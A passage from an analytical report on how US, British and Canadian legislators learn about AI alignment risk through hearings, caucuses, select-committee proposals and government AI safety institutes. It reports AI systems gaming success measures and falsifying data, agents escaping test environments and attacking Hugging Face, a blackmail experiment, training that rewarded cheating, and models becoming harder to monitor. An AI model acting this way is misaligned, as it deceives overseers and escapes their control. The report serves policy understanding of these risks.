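| Remedy acts on the mechanism | No, demands the result | None offered | Accepts a red line, offers no way to enforce it | Only indirectly, by defending the budget for federal standards work |

### What nobody picked up

The five-minute rounds also allowed a contradiction in Clark's testimony to go unchallenged. Representative Johnson, a Republican, suspected that safety and speed were in conflict. Clark disagreed and compared AI with cars, which people buy because they have seat belts and airbags. "So far, we do not see there being a tradeoff here", he said. Near the end, the Democrat Ro Khanna asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should require outside verification. Clark said that the question illustrated the challenge of "weighing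 safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible", and that it was too early for a requirement.

His position may have been consistent, since customers might want safe products even though a badly designed rule would slow companies down. But no member asked him to explain it, and he was the only witness from a company that such a rule would cover.

In his opening statement, Beall urged Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risks of losing control of AI and of somebody turning it into a weapon. No member asked him how it would work or what it could measure. Mahnken said he suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risks. He offered no evidence, and nobody asked for any.

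The published record lets readers check predictions later. Clark expected AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a data center" to be possible by late 2026 or early 2027. He also told Khanna that standard national security tests should ideally be ready within a year. A committee that called him back could start with those two statements.

### Hearings about benefits

Committee chairs can keep alignment risk off the agenda without arguing against it. On 3 March 2026, a Senate Commerce subcommittee chaired by the Republican Ted Budd held a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help: AI That Improves Safety, Productivity, and Care". According to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026), three of the four witnesses came from the companies Rad AI, Agility Robotics and Siemens. The fourth, Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, objected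 to the purely optimistic framing on the grounds that the government had spent too little on AI research.

The subject was worth a hearing, because legislators need to know about AI's benefits before they restrict it. The witness from Rad AI said that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable an estimated 800,000 Americans a year and that AI already helps doctors catch some dangerous conditions. Siemens reported that industrial AI had halved the time its machines stood idle.

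"Safety" in the hearing's title meant safer workplaces and hospitals, but Legis1 calls the event an "AI safety hearing". Anyone who searched for that phrase to measure Congress's interest in alignment risk would count a hearing designed to direct attention to other subjects.

Representative Dave Min warned of a revolution at a roundtable that the House Oversight Committee held in April instead of a formal hearing. Members may speak more freely at a roundtable, but roundtables often leave no full transcript, so outsiders have to judge them by the few sentences that reach the press.

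Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-wrote the draft federal framework for frontier models, chairs the House Science Committee's research subcommittee. The subcommittee's witnesses varied a good deal in 2026. In January it heard only Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office (House Science Committee, *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan*, 2026). Members can learn the administration's plans from a single government witness, but no other witness is there to disagree. At an April hearing on robots, it heard a robot company's chief executive, the heads of two trade associations and an economist (House Science Committee, *Robots Made in America*, 2026).

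On 1 December the subcommittee met to discuss how AI is "improving American lives and advancing discovery". The House Science Committee's *Innovation at Work* (2026) lists four witnesses: Tao and three founders or heads of other organisations, two of them in the life sciences.

Tao began with the benefits. Calculations and proofreading that used to take mathematicians weeks or months now take hours, and researchers can study thousands of questions at once. But answers now arrive faster than anyone can understand where they came from, which he thought was a warning to other professions.

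He then explained that AI does best on tasks where someone can quickly check the result, and that on other tasks it may take dangerous shortcuts. He said there were many known cases in which AI tools had gamed the measure of success, or had misinterpreted or even falsified data, to achieve their assigned goals. He added that safeguards that catch human error and fraud might be "grossly inadequate" for a frontier model.

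Tao described reward hacking and the limits of testing at a hearing about AI's benefits, without using either term. His evidence was weaker, since he gave no specific case and did not say how often such things happen. He recommended strenuous testing, regulation, research and training many more people to audit AI systems. Testing and auditing address the problem directly, provided that testers allow for models that game tests too.

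He also asked Congress to restore the Office of Technology Assessment. Obernolte, who chaired the hearing, had co-sponsored a bill to do so a month earlier.

### Canadian hearings on superintelligence

Canadian legislators gave superintelligence much more time. In September 2025 the House of Commons ethics committee adopted a motion to study the challenges of AI and its regulation. Like a British select committee, the committee can hear witnesses over several months, report, and ask the government to respond.

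On 1 December, Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics spent an hour with Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety research company (*Evidence*, 2025). They explained that developers train AI models without fully understanding them, and warned that a system good enough to build better ones might start a process that people can't stop. They asked Canada to ban the development of superintelligence at home and to negotiate an international ban.

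Some of the questions made the testimony more useful. Ms Lapointe asked what exactly an AI safety institute should measure. Alfour replied that researchers already measure how well models persuade people and attack computers, and that they should also track how few people a company needs to develop its next AI. Legislators could require companies to report that number.

Mr Barrett asked how to protect Canadians from malicious uses of AI, such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. One witness separated this misuse from the risk of systems that nobody can control. He recommended rules on applications and strict liability for companies to address misuse. He wanted rules on development to address uncontrollable systems, because it would be too late to act after someone had built one. In the opening statement in Washington, Clark had also separated the two risks but had not proposed a different kind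 of rule for each.

Mr Sari asked whether the witnesses would halt the development of such technology or its use. He said their comparison with nuclear weapons had a weakness, because software crosses borders far more easily. The witnesses agreed that this made control harder. They said they did not want to stop all AI and enjoyed using many current products.

Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois raised the objection that all this was alarmist and that superintelligence was still far away. He then answered it himself by citing the exponential growth of computing power and the rapid progress of models, and asked the witnesses whether they agreed, which they did. A sceptic would have asked why more computing power should lead to superintelligence, or why a superintelligent system would resist control.

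The witnesses also left out conditions that Clark had included in Washington. Alfour said institutes had shown that some AI systems could already manipulate people and "sometimes even break containment". He did not say which systems or whether this had happened in staged tests, and no member asked. An MP who repeated the claim accurately would still fail the test on evidence.

Nobody in the first hour represented experts who think the danger is small. One of the two witnesses planned for the second hour could not attend. The other, a lawyer named Carole Piovesan, mentioned that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, disagrees with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton about where the technology is going. Barrett asked her when superintelligence might arrive and what the worst outcomes would be. She said she was not a technologist but had heard that superintelligence was "decades away or less". She lacked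 the technical expertise to help members decide which experts were right.

Witnesses from the same side of the debate also appeared at later sessions. On 26 January 2026 the committee's witnesses included the founder of a Canadian AI governance and safety group (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2026) and the head of the campaign group ControlAI (openparliament.ca). Leahy and Alfour also had connections with ControlAI, and in April Leahy, by then its US director, testified to a Canadian Senate committee. To understand the disagreement, the committee would also have needed to question someone like LeCun at length.

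Still, a longer study lets members put one witness's proposal to another. The week before, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that works on AI risk, had told the committee that a global shutdown of advanced AI was not yet politically feasible. He wanted countries to build an "off-switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI development later. Thériault summarised this for Leahy and Alfour and asked what they thought.

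They saw value in such a switch but objected to relying on one. They said people would probably not recognise the first superintelligent system until it was too late to stop it, so governments had to control development beforehand. Thériault then asked how governments could restrict the technologies that lead to superintelligence. The answer included limits on publishing models, since nobody can take back a published model, and stop buttons for data centres.

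## Caucuses, task forces and select committees

The Canadian committee had clerks, a transcript and the right to a government reply. Legislators also learn about AI in looser groups that lack some or all of these. The table ranks the main kinds of group roughly from weakest to strongest. "Select committee" here means, as in American usage, a temporary committee that Congress sets up for one subject.

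| Body | Own staff | How long it lasts | Can compel witnesses? | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucus or all-party group | Usually none | As long as members keep it going | No | Letters, statements, sometimes notes of meetings |
| Party commission | Mostly borrowed | Until it has advised the party's leaders | No | A policy plan for one party |
| Task force | Mostly borrowed | A fixed term | Usually not | A report |
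| Select committee | Yes | Usually one two-year Congress, unless renewed | Sometimes | Transcripts, reports, recommendations |
| Permanent joint committee | Yes | Until Congress abolishes it | Usually | All of these, and sometimes bills |

Staff matter most for retaining what a legislature learns. A member may deal with a dozen subjects in a day, but a committee's staff specialist can keep the notes, spot when a witness contradicts last year's testimony and explain the background to newcomers.

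### Caucuses and all-party groups

Representatives John Delaney and Pete Olson started the House's first AI caucus in 2017, and Senators Martin Heinrich and Rob Portman started one in the Senate two years later. Under House rules, a caucus can't hire its own staff or take outside money, so the chairs' aides organise meetings on top of their other work. When those aides change jobs, they tend to take their contacts and notes with them.

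The Senate caucus had its clearest influence through its chairs. Heinrich and Mike Rounds, who had succeeded Portman as co-chair, were two of the four senators who published a roadmap for AI policy in May 2024. The four asked Senate committees to define AGI better and to assess how likely and how dangerous it was. The request was sensible, but a caucus cannot make a committee carry it out.

On 19 November 2026, George Whitesides, Nathaniel Moran and Don Beyer launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, the first in Congress to concentrate on the risks of advanced AI. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) lists 26 founding members besides the three chairs. Twenty-one of the 29 are Democrats and eight are Republicans.

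The founders list "catastrophic misuse" and "loss of control over advanced systems" as separate dangers, and they point out that no human directed the break-in at Hugging Face. They also mention three incidents in which Anthropic's models escaped cybersecurity tests and got into other organisations' systems. But they attribute the Hugging Face attack to "an experimental OpenAI agent", whereas METR found that about 700 agents joined it. This difference matters to anyone drafting a law, because containing one agent is a different problem from stopping hundreds of agents from helping one another.

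Two of the caucus's five tasks are educational. After a serious incident, it plans to have developers, technical experts and officials brief members and their staff. It will also keep offices informed and put them in touch with outside experts. The other three tasks are to promote AI safety legislation, raise public awareness and help shape Congress's agenda, partly by giving members outside the relevant committees a way to contribute.

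A caucus could hold such a briefing within days, much sooner than a committee could hold a formal hearing, but its chairs would not have to publish a transcript or invite a sceptic. Because the caucus also campaigns for new laws, members who doubt the need for them have little reason to come. Of the four members who raised alignment risk at the China committee's hearing in June 2025, only Moran is on the founding list. Bill Foster, Brad Sherman and Ted Lieu, who are also on it, were already interested in the subject.

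Caucuses with broader purposes also take up AI. In September 2026 the chairs and AI working group of the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan House group, wrote to President Trump as he met China's president, Xi Jinping. They wanted the two countries to coordinate on testing and incident reporting, and wanted clear consequences for AI-enabled cyberattacks on American infrastructure. Testing and reporting could help with alignment risk, while the threat of consequences addresses misuse.

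Britain lets outsiders run and pay for such groups. Big Innovation Centre, a London think tank, has provided the secretariat of the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence, with funding from corporate sponsors that have included Deloitte and PwC, which sell advice on using AI. The money gives the group staff to organise meetings and write them up, which an American caucus lacks. It also gives businesses with an interest in AI a part in bringing speakers and parliamentarians together. Parliament requires such groups to register significant outside support, so members can at least find out who is paying.

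### The House Task Force of 2024

Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries launched the Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence in February 2024. It had 24 members, half from each party, according to DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024). Jay Obernolte chaired it, with Lieu as co-chair.

The members consulted business leaders, officials, technical experts and academics for almost a year. In December they published a 273-page report with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. The Computing Research Association summarises the report in *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report*.

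None of the report's 15 chapters is about loss of control. They cover subjects such as civil rights, intellectual property, health care, farming, data centres and whether developers should release their models openly. The Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, called the analysis thoughtful but complained in *How Congress Dropped the Ball on AI Safety* that the word "catastrophic" appears only once, in a footnote. A word count is a crude test, because a writer can describe a danger in other terms, but a member who read only the chapter titles would not learn that alignment risk was a subject.

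The Task Force's principles help explain the gap. Members wanted to identify which problems were new, proceed in small steps and leave regulation to the agencies that already oversee each sector. Regulating by sector works well for many uses of AI. If a bank's AI system unfairly rejects loan applicants, a banking regulator can deal with it. But an AI agent that attacks another company during a test does not belong to any sector, so a purely sectoral system might leave nobody responsible for it.

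The need for agreement probably mattered too. Experts disagree about loss of control, and a group of 24 that wants consensus can most easily agree to say little about it. Saying more was possible, since the Lords committee had agreed earlier that year on rough odds of a catastrophe.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomed the report in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024), saying its findings "closely align" with the Chamber's own call for sector-specific rules. One critic quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* objected that it focused mainly on national security and expanding the energy supply. Neither reaction shows who influenced the Task Force's views, which its members might have reached without hearing from any company.

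The Task Force also tried to pass on its work by urging the House Armed Services Committee to lead hearings on military AI, noting that not all lawmakers are AI experts (The Washington Times, 2024). But the Task Force ended with that Congress a few weeks later, leaving no staff to remind the committee or help it prepare. Two of its 24 members, Anna Eshoo and Michelle Steel, left the House at the same time.

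Neal Dunn served on the Task Force, which may have made him more comfortable with the subject by the time of the China committee's hearing. But at the hearing he asked about Anthropic's blackmail experiment, which the company published only after the Task Force had ended.

### How much reached the 2026 draft

The draft Great American AI Act is the best place to look for the Task Force's influence. Obernolte released it in June 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had not been on the Task Force.

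The question of whether federal law should override state AI laws clearly carried over from the Task Force to Obernolte and Trahan's draft. The Task Force had devoted a chapter to the question but left it unanswered, recommending a study of the rules that already applied. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that the draft would override state laws on AI development for three years.

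The rules for frontier developers are harder to trace to the report. Obernolte and Trahan introduced them separately in July as the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia describes as drawn from the larger draft (*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill would require companies that build the most powerful systems to disclose risks, submit to independent safety reviews and report dangerous incidents to the government (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

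These duties apply to whoever builds a powerful system, regardless of the sector that uses it. This differs greatly from the 2024 framework and suits alignment risk better. For example, an independent reviewer could ask what a training run rewarded, and an incident report could alert other companies. In a case like Hugging Face, though, the duties would help only if they applied to models still in testing.

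California is a more likely source for this part than the Task Force. Its legislature passed a law in 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The improvement in models since 2024 may also have changed Obernolte's mind. He and Trahan released the draft before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so they weren't reacting to that news. The draft is a good sign for Obernolte's understanding, but it doesn't show that the other 23 Task Force members had also changed their views.

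Lieu did not support the draft. He leads the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy with Valerie Foushee, another former Task Force member, and Josh Gottheimer. The day the draft came out, the commission said it could not back a bill that "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Labour unions, civil liberties campaigners and the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed overriding state laws. The Republican majority leader, Steve Scalise, said he would look to Brett Guthrie's committee for AI legislation, not to Obernolte.

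The Task Force's two leaders spent most of 2024 studying the same evidence, but they disagreed about a bill 18 months later. Legislators can study together and still disagree about how strict a law should be, or whether California should be able to go further than Congress. A party commission also has a different job from a task force. Lieu told Roll Call that the commission would have a framework ready for Jeffries by the end of the year, for use if Democrats won control. The framework may be good, but Republicans will have had no part in writing it.

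The Task Force seems to have had its most lasting effect on working relationships. In September 2026 ten members, including Obernolte, Lieu and four others who had been on the Task Force, asked House leaders to act on what they called "warning shots before true catastrophes occur". Eight Task Force members joined the new safety caucus in November, where Obernolte and Trahan now sit with all three leaders of the commission that rejected their draft. Some of them would surely have worked together anyway, because party leaders had chosen many people for the Task Force who already cared about AI.

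### The select committee proposals

After public warnings from Anthropic researchers in September, several Democrats asked for a stronger body. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Senate's leaders proposing a select committee with bipartisan leadership and subpoena power that would start work with the next Congress. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that Lieu had privately suggested something similar to House Democratic leaders. Senator Ben Ray Luján made a similar call on 29 September, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026).

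Gallego's reasoning would satisfy the test on uncertainty, because he wrote that Congress did not need to settle the experts' disagreements about "timelines or probabilities" before responding. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from his office, lists duties covering national security, jobs, children, privacy, elections, infrastructure and energy, but does not name loss of control. A committee could therefore work through the whole list and hardly discuss the researchers' warnings about AI that improves itself, which prompted his letter.

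The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, proposes a committee of both chambers with a narrower subject, the danger of automated AI research and development, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*. Such a committee would be much less likely to spend its time on data centres, but it would also have less to offer a member whose voters are worried about their jobs.

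The proposals also differ in how much power the committee would have. Gallego's letter refers to legislative recommendations, which other committees could ignore. By late November he was saying a single select committee could write laws within six months, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Gallego Calls for Ban on Self-Learning AI, Pre-Release Safety Tests* (2026). In the same interview he called for a ban on AI that teaches itself. Taken literally, this could prohibit reinforcement learning, where models learn by trial and error. He presumably meant systems that build their own successors, and a committee with technical staff could make sure the bill covered only those.

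Some House members privately objected that a new panel would clash with existing committees, though most of Solender's sources thought the idea had wide support. The chairs of established committees had similarly defended their jurisdiction when House Democrats created a select committee on climate change in 2019, and the new committee got neither subpoena power nor the right to write bills. Republicans let it lapse when they took over the House in 2023.

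Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, instead suggests a bipartisan commission with members from inside and outside government. She cites the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a precedent for reaching agreement quickly. A commission would avoid most of the fight over jurisdiction because it would take no bills away from existing committees. But its members would do most of the learning, and Congress would receive another report. The 11 September commission also recommended that Congress reorganise its own oversight of intelligence, and suggested a joint committee as one option. Congress accepted many of the commission's other proposals but never created that committee.

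### Whether one panel can learn for everyone

A senior Democrat on an existing select committee, speaking anonymously to Solender, wanted one for AI because "it would be a waste" to have staff learn extensively about the subject when the panel could "do that work for me". The member supported the idea despite thinking that the researcher who had started the September alarm was wrong, and said extreme predictions usually damaged a visitor's credibility.

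Congress has good reason to divide the work of learning about AI. Few members study crop insurance or spy satellites, and the rest rely on colleagues who do. If each of the 535 offices trained its own AI specialist, many would learn the same things badly. One well-staffed panel could question a company for a whole day, keep the transcript and call the same witness back a year later.

But the other members still vote on the panel's bills, and many will write AI rules of their own. The anonymous Democrat is the senior minority member of a committee, a position whose holder normally becomes chair when control changes in January. If that committee handles defence, banking or health, it will have to make decisions about AI whether or not a select committee exists. Its members need to be able to recognise a question about alignment risk and know who could help them answer it.

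Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin's model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress set up in 1946. The committee had members from both chambers, expert staff and the right to send bills to the floor, and the law required the atomic energy agency to keep it informed. It knew more about nuclear technology than the rest of Congress, and other members largely deferred to it. Critics complained that it had become a promoter of nuclear power, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

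Atomic energy was also easier to give to one committee. In 1946 the federal government owned nearly all of the important facilities and information, but private companies build frontier AI, and hospitals, banks and schools already use it. A single AI committee would also give AI companies one obvious target for their lobbying. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican who is leaving Congress, already thinks technology executives write the laws meant to regulate them.

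A select committee could reduce these problems by taking its members from the committees that handle defence, finance, health and science, and having them report back to those committees. Its staff could answer questions from any office, as the Congressional Research Service does. It could also publish full transcripts, as the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party did for its June 2025 hearing, whereas a caucus briefing would rarely leave a transcript.

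As of early December 2026, neither chamber had created a select committee on AI. In September, Jeffries had not decided whether to pursue one. *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reported on 20 November that Senate Democrats were still debating how best to act quickly. On 7 December, Slotkin (2026) repeated her call for a joint committee with "full power to pass laws" and oversee the industry.

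Democrats will control both chambers from January. They could create a select committee in the House with only their own votes, but a minority could delay one in the Senate. Both chambers would have to agree to a joint committee. The new safety caucus doesn't need a vote, but it will have to register again when the new Congress begins, less than two months after the caucus launched.

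## Government AI safety institutes as advisers to legislators

Any new select committee on AI would need to know how the latest models behave, but no legislature has the staff or equipment to test them. Some governments do, through AI safety institutes that test advanced AI systems and study their risks, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both employ specialists, and companies let them examine some models before public release. In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

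The institutes can also test models in ways that customers can't. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* describes tests in which AISI gave models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do.

AISI's cyber tests measure the length of the tasks that AI models can reliably finish, based on how long a human expert would need. The minister for AI told parliament that, according to results from May 2026, this length had doubled every five months since late 2024 (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). That is roughly a fivefold increase each year, and the newest models were well above the trend. A parliamentary science office could not have produced this result, though it could explain it to members.

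### Whom the institutes answer to

Both institutes belong to the executive. Narayan told an MP in April 2026 that AISI's role was to build evidence "to inform government decision making". Its staff are civil servants, who under long-standing British government guidance give evidence to select committees on behalf of ministers and under their direction. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, and the White House budget office normally reviews agencies' testimony before Congress receives it. A director can explain a test result to a committee but would find it hard to say that the minister had misread it.

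The institutes also depend on the companies for access to models. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to an MP who had asked about making tests compulsory, Narayan (2025) says that AISI tests models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers. A company that dislikes what an institute publishes can stop sharing its models, so both institutes have a reason to keep companies' secrets.

In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had. Narayan replied that the government did not give a "running commentary" on which models were being tested. Five months later a minister volunteered the news about Mythos and Fable. Ministers decided what parliament would hear and when, though Anthropic may have agreed to that disclosure.

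The British government also wants its experts to give it a single assessment. In October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre that draws on AISI's specialists. He said it would give government "a single version of the truth" (Constantin, 2026, *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*). This should help ministers who would otherwise get competing views from different departments. But legislators often learn most from hearing where experts disagree, and they will not see the disagreements that the centre settles in private.

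### How findings reach parliament

AISI published its first overview of its results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, on 18 December 2025. The report covered more than 30 models tested over two years, but combined the results to show general trends, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). When an MP asked about the risks of AI a few weeks later, Narayan referred to a recently published AISI assessment.

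Written questions let members get information from the institute with little effort, although a minister signs the answers. Some of the questions are good. In March 2026, one MP asked how AISI hears about AI incidents in critical infrastructure. In the question, which Narayan answered, the MP distinguished between models' ability to evade human control and their "propensity" to take misaligned actions. A rise in hacking skill is evidence about that ability but not about the propensity. Another MP asked how the government defines loss of control. Narayan replied that many experts take the possibility seriously and that AISI was researching it.

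The fullest account came in Narayan's written statement to both Houses on 7 September, after a summer of incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself. He told members that all the incidents had happened during testing or development, in some cases with safeguards deliberately reduced or with tasks that were impossible to complete. Testers had told some models that they were in a simulation, and the models continued to treat their environment as simulated after they reached the real internet. Legislatures are unlikely to get a much more careful description of evidence from a minister.

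Narayan's statement also correctly described the scale, with hundreds of agents working together over several days. Three days earlier, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had asked him about "several OpenAI agents" in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026).

His account of what caused the incidents was much weaker. He said they occurred because very capable models were operating without strong enough controls, which explains how the agents got out but not why they tried. OpenAI had found that its training reinforced complicated forms of cheating, but the statement does not mention training. Most of its remedies, such as monitoring, official guidance and a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, concern cybersecurity. An MP who relied on the statement would know to ask whether a test environment was secure, but probably not to ask what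 the training had rewarded.

Members also could not question the minister on the spot, because a written statement involves no debate. They might have asked about his claim that existing good practice would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. AISI's own incident also warranted questions. To its credit, the institute stopped the work concerned, investigated and published the results. But the minister who reported the incident is also responsible for AISI, so members needed someone else to tell them whether its precautions had been good enough.

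### Getting the institute to appear

A minister usually speaks for AISI when a committee wants to hear about its work. Narayan was the only witness when the Joint Committee on Human Rights took evidence on 25 February for *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). On 8 July he and two other ministers gave evidence to the Business and Trade Committee's inquiry *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

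In July that committee also asked to meet AISI. On 7 September the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that AISI had not confirmed a meeting for almost two months. AISI had then offered a date when parliament would not be sitting. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament", Byrne (2026) wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, and he sent the minister a copy. The delay may have been innocent, since parliament was in recess for much of that time and AISI had its own incident to deal with. Narayan welcomed the committee's plan for a hearing on AI security later that month.

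De Zoete appeared on 13 October, about three months after the request. By then the committee had a new name and had opened a new inquiry. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists him on the last of three panels, with the most senior civil servant in the Cabinet Office and a director general from the business department. MPs had already heard from four AI companies, and OpenAI had told them that more incidents might come to light.

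The first panel included Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist. People who have left an institute can speak without a minister's direction, and they still understand how it tests models. But their knowledge goes out of date quickly, and a new employer may influence what they say.

The committee's announcement the next day, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), quotes Byrne on "the admission from senior officials" that the government had not decided how or when to act. MPs had learned something important about government policy, but the announcement contains no finding from AISI's tests.

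Five weeks later the committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It calls AISI's work "invaluable", but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models or disclosure of incidents. It lists ten gaps in British law and policy, including weak controls on training, containment and the use of models inside companies. Stronger controls at these stages would be a good remedy for alignment risk, because a law that applied only from public release would have missed the main model in the Hugging Face attack. However, the summary says that agents broke out of test environments without mentioning that testers had reduced some of the safeguards.

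Demonstrations and closed briefings leave even less of a record. An institute could show members a model cheating on a test, and they would probably remember that longer than a written answer. But public documents contain little about how often AISI or CAISI gives legislators such demonstrations, or what the members who attend remember.

AISI's two directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026. His office published the letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026), as did the institute (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Members of parliament could read it at the same time as everyone else.

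### What members do with the findings

An exchange during question time in the House of Lords on 3 February 2026 shows how easily details change in debate. The minister began by saying that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. The next speaker took this as a forecast that superintelligent AI would arrive within "the next couple of years". Later, another peer said most experts predicted it would arrive between 2040 and 2045, if at all. In the transcript, Westminster Brief's *AI Superintelligence* (2026), nobody tries to reconcile the three timelines.

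The minister also said that AISI had conducted more than 30 tests "in the last couple of months" against "clear red lines". The previous October, Narayan had said that AISI had tested more than 30 models since November 2023. The minister probably described two years of work as if it had taken two months, though both figures could be right because testers can run many tests on one model. The term "red lines" was also misleading, because it suggests that AISI could stop a company from releasing a model that crossed one.

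One peer at the same session cited the second International AI Safety Report on the day it came out. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, governments agreed to commission these reports, and AISI provides the staff who coordinate them. The reports review published research and do not include new tests of models or recommend particular policies. They are therefore slower than an institute's own tests, but a legislator can cite them without relying on the word of a single government or company.

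The peer correctly described the report as finding that AI was improving faster than anticipated, and used this to ask for an expert group on superintelligence. The question did not cover how such a system might come to have the wrong aims, or the uncertainty that the report stresses. The minister answered with the figure for AISI's tests and did not say whether the government would set up the group.

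Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, used the first edition better in a 2025 letter that he placed in the libraries of both Houses. He took from it that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and added that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks. The letter meets the tests on separating the two risks and on uncertainty, and he wrote it more than a year before the Hugging Face attack. He also promised to keep both Houses informed about AISI's work.

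In a January 2026 opening statement, published by the House Science Committee, US Representative Jay Obernolte praised CAISI for its "strong report last fall assessing the national security implications posed by DeepSeek", a Chinese AI company. His remark is accurate but mentions none of the results. CAISI had found, for example, that agents running on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. This finding mainly concerns security and misuse, and is of little help with alignment risk, which American models also pose.

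The White House's Michael Kratsios was the only witness, so CAISI wasn't there to explain the finding. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, spoke of "independent model evaluations that the private sector can trust" (Lima-Strong 2026, *Transcript*). A company may well regard a Commerce Department test as independent, but a member of the opposing party has more reason to ask who approved the release of its results.

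Senators also tend to bypass CAISI and go to more senior officials. In October 2026 Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to Kratsios and to Jay Clayton, who leads the president's task force on superintelligence, to ask for a comprehensive approach to AI safety (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). Senators had already turned to independent evaluators such as METR for an account of the Hugging Face attack.

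Legislators in both countries seem to cite the institutes more often than their findings. Ministers mention the institutes to reassure, and committees mention them to argue that they need more power, neither of which requires understanding the institutes' tests. In December 2026 AISI reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. How long it takes a member to raise this accurately in a debate will be a fair measure of how quickly findings reach legislators.

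### A bill to put CAISI into law

The Biden administration created CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk reports that the Trump administration kept it but changed its name and mission statement. As long as CAISI has no statute of its own, a commerce secretary can change its purpose again or close it.

On 18 June 2026 Obernolte, the Democrat Valerie Foushee and three other members introduced the US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) to give it one. The bill would also change "Standards" to "Security" in its name, making it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and keeping the initials. The bill's 16 June text mistakenly keeps "Standards" in its entry for the table of contents. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the larger Great American AI Act also uses the old name.

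The bill would add a small duty to inform Congress. The commerce secretary would have to send the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee an annual report on the centre's budget, goals and staffing, competition with foreign adversaries, and new AI capabilities that might affect national or economic security. A conscientious secretary could describe loss of control under the last heading, but the bill doesn't mention it. Its specific duties concern misuse, attacks on AI systems, weapons and rival countries.

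Under the bill, CAISI would not have to answer members' questions or tell Congress about a serious incident. Its director "may" publish test results and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office, but the bill provides no channel for sending them directly to Congress. Information from companies would not be made public unless they agreed, and no government body could use it to regulate them. These protections might make companies more candid. They neither forbid CAISI from briefing a committee in private nor require it to.

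Congress required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "fully and currently informed". A similar requirement in this bill would let members learn about a dangerous test result within days, instead of in the next annual report.

The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The members had not settled how much money the centre needs. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2026, and the bill would authorise $20 million a year and let it hire up to 15 technical experts on special terms. Obernolte called the money "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports the same figure in his larger draft. Babin said in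 his opening statement, published by the House Science Committee, that the right figure might be higher still.

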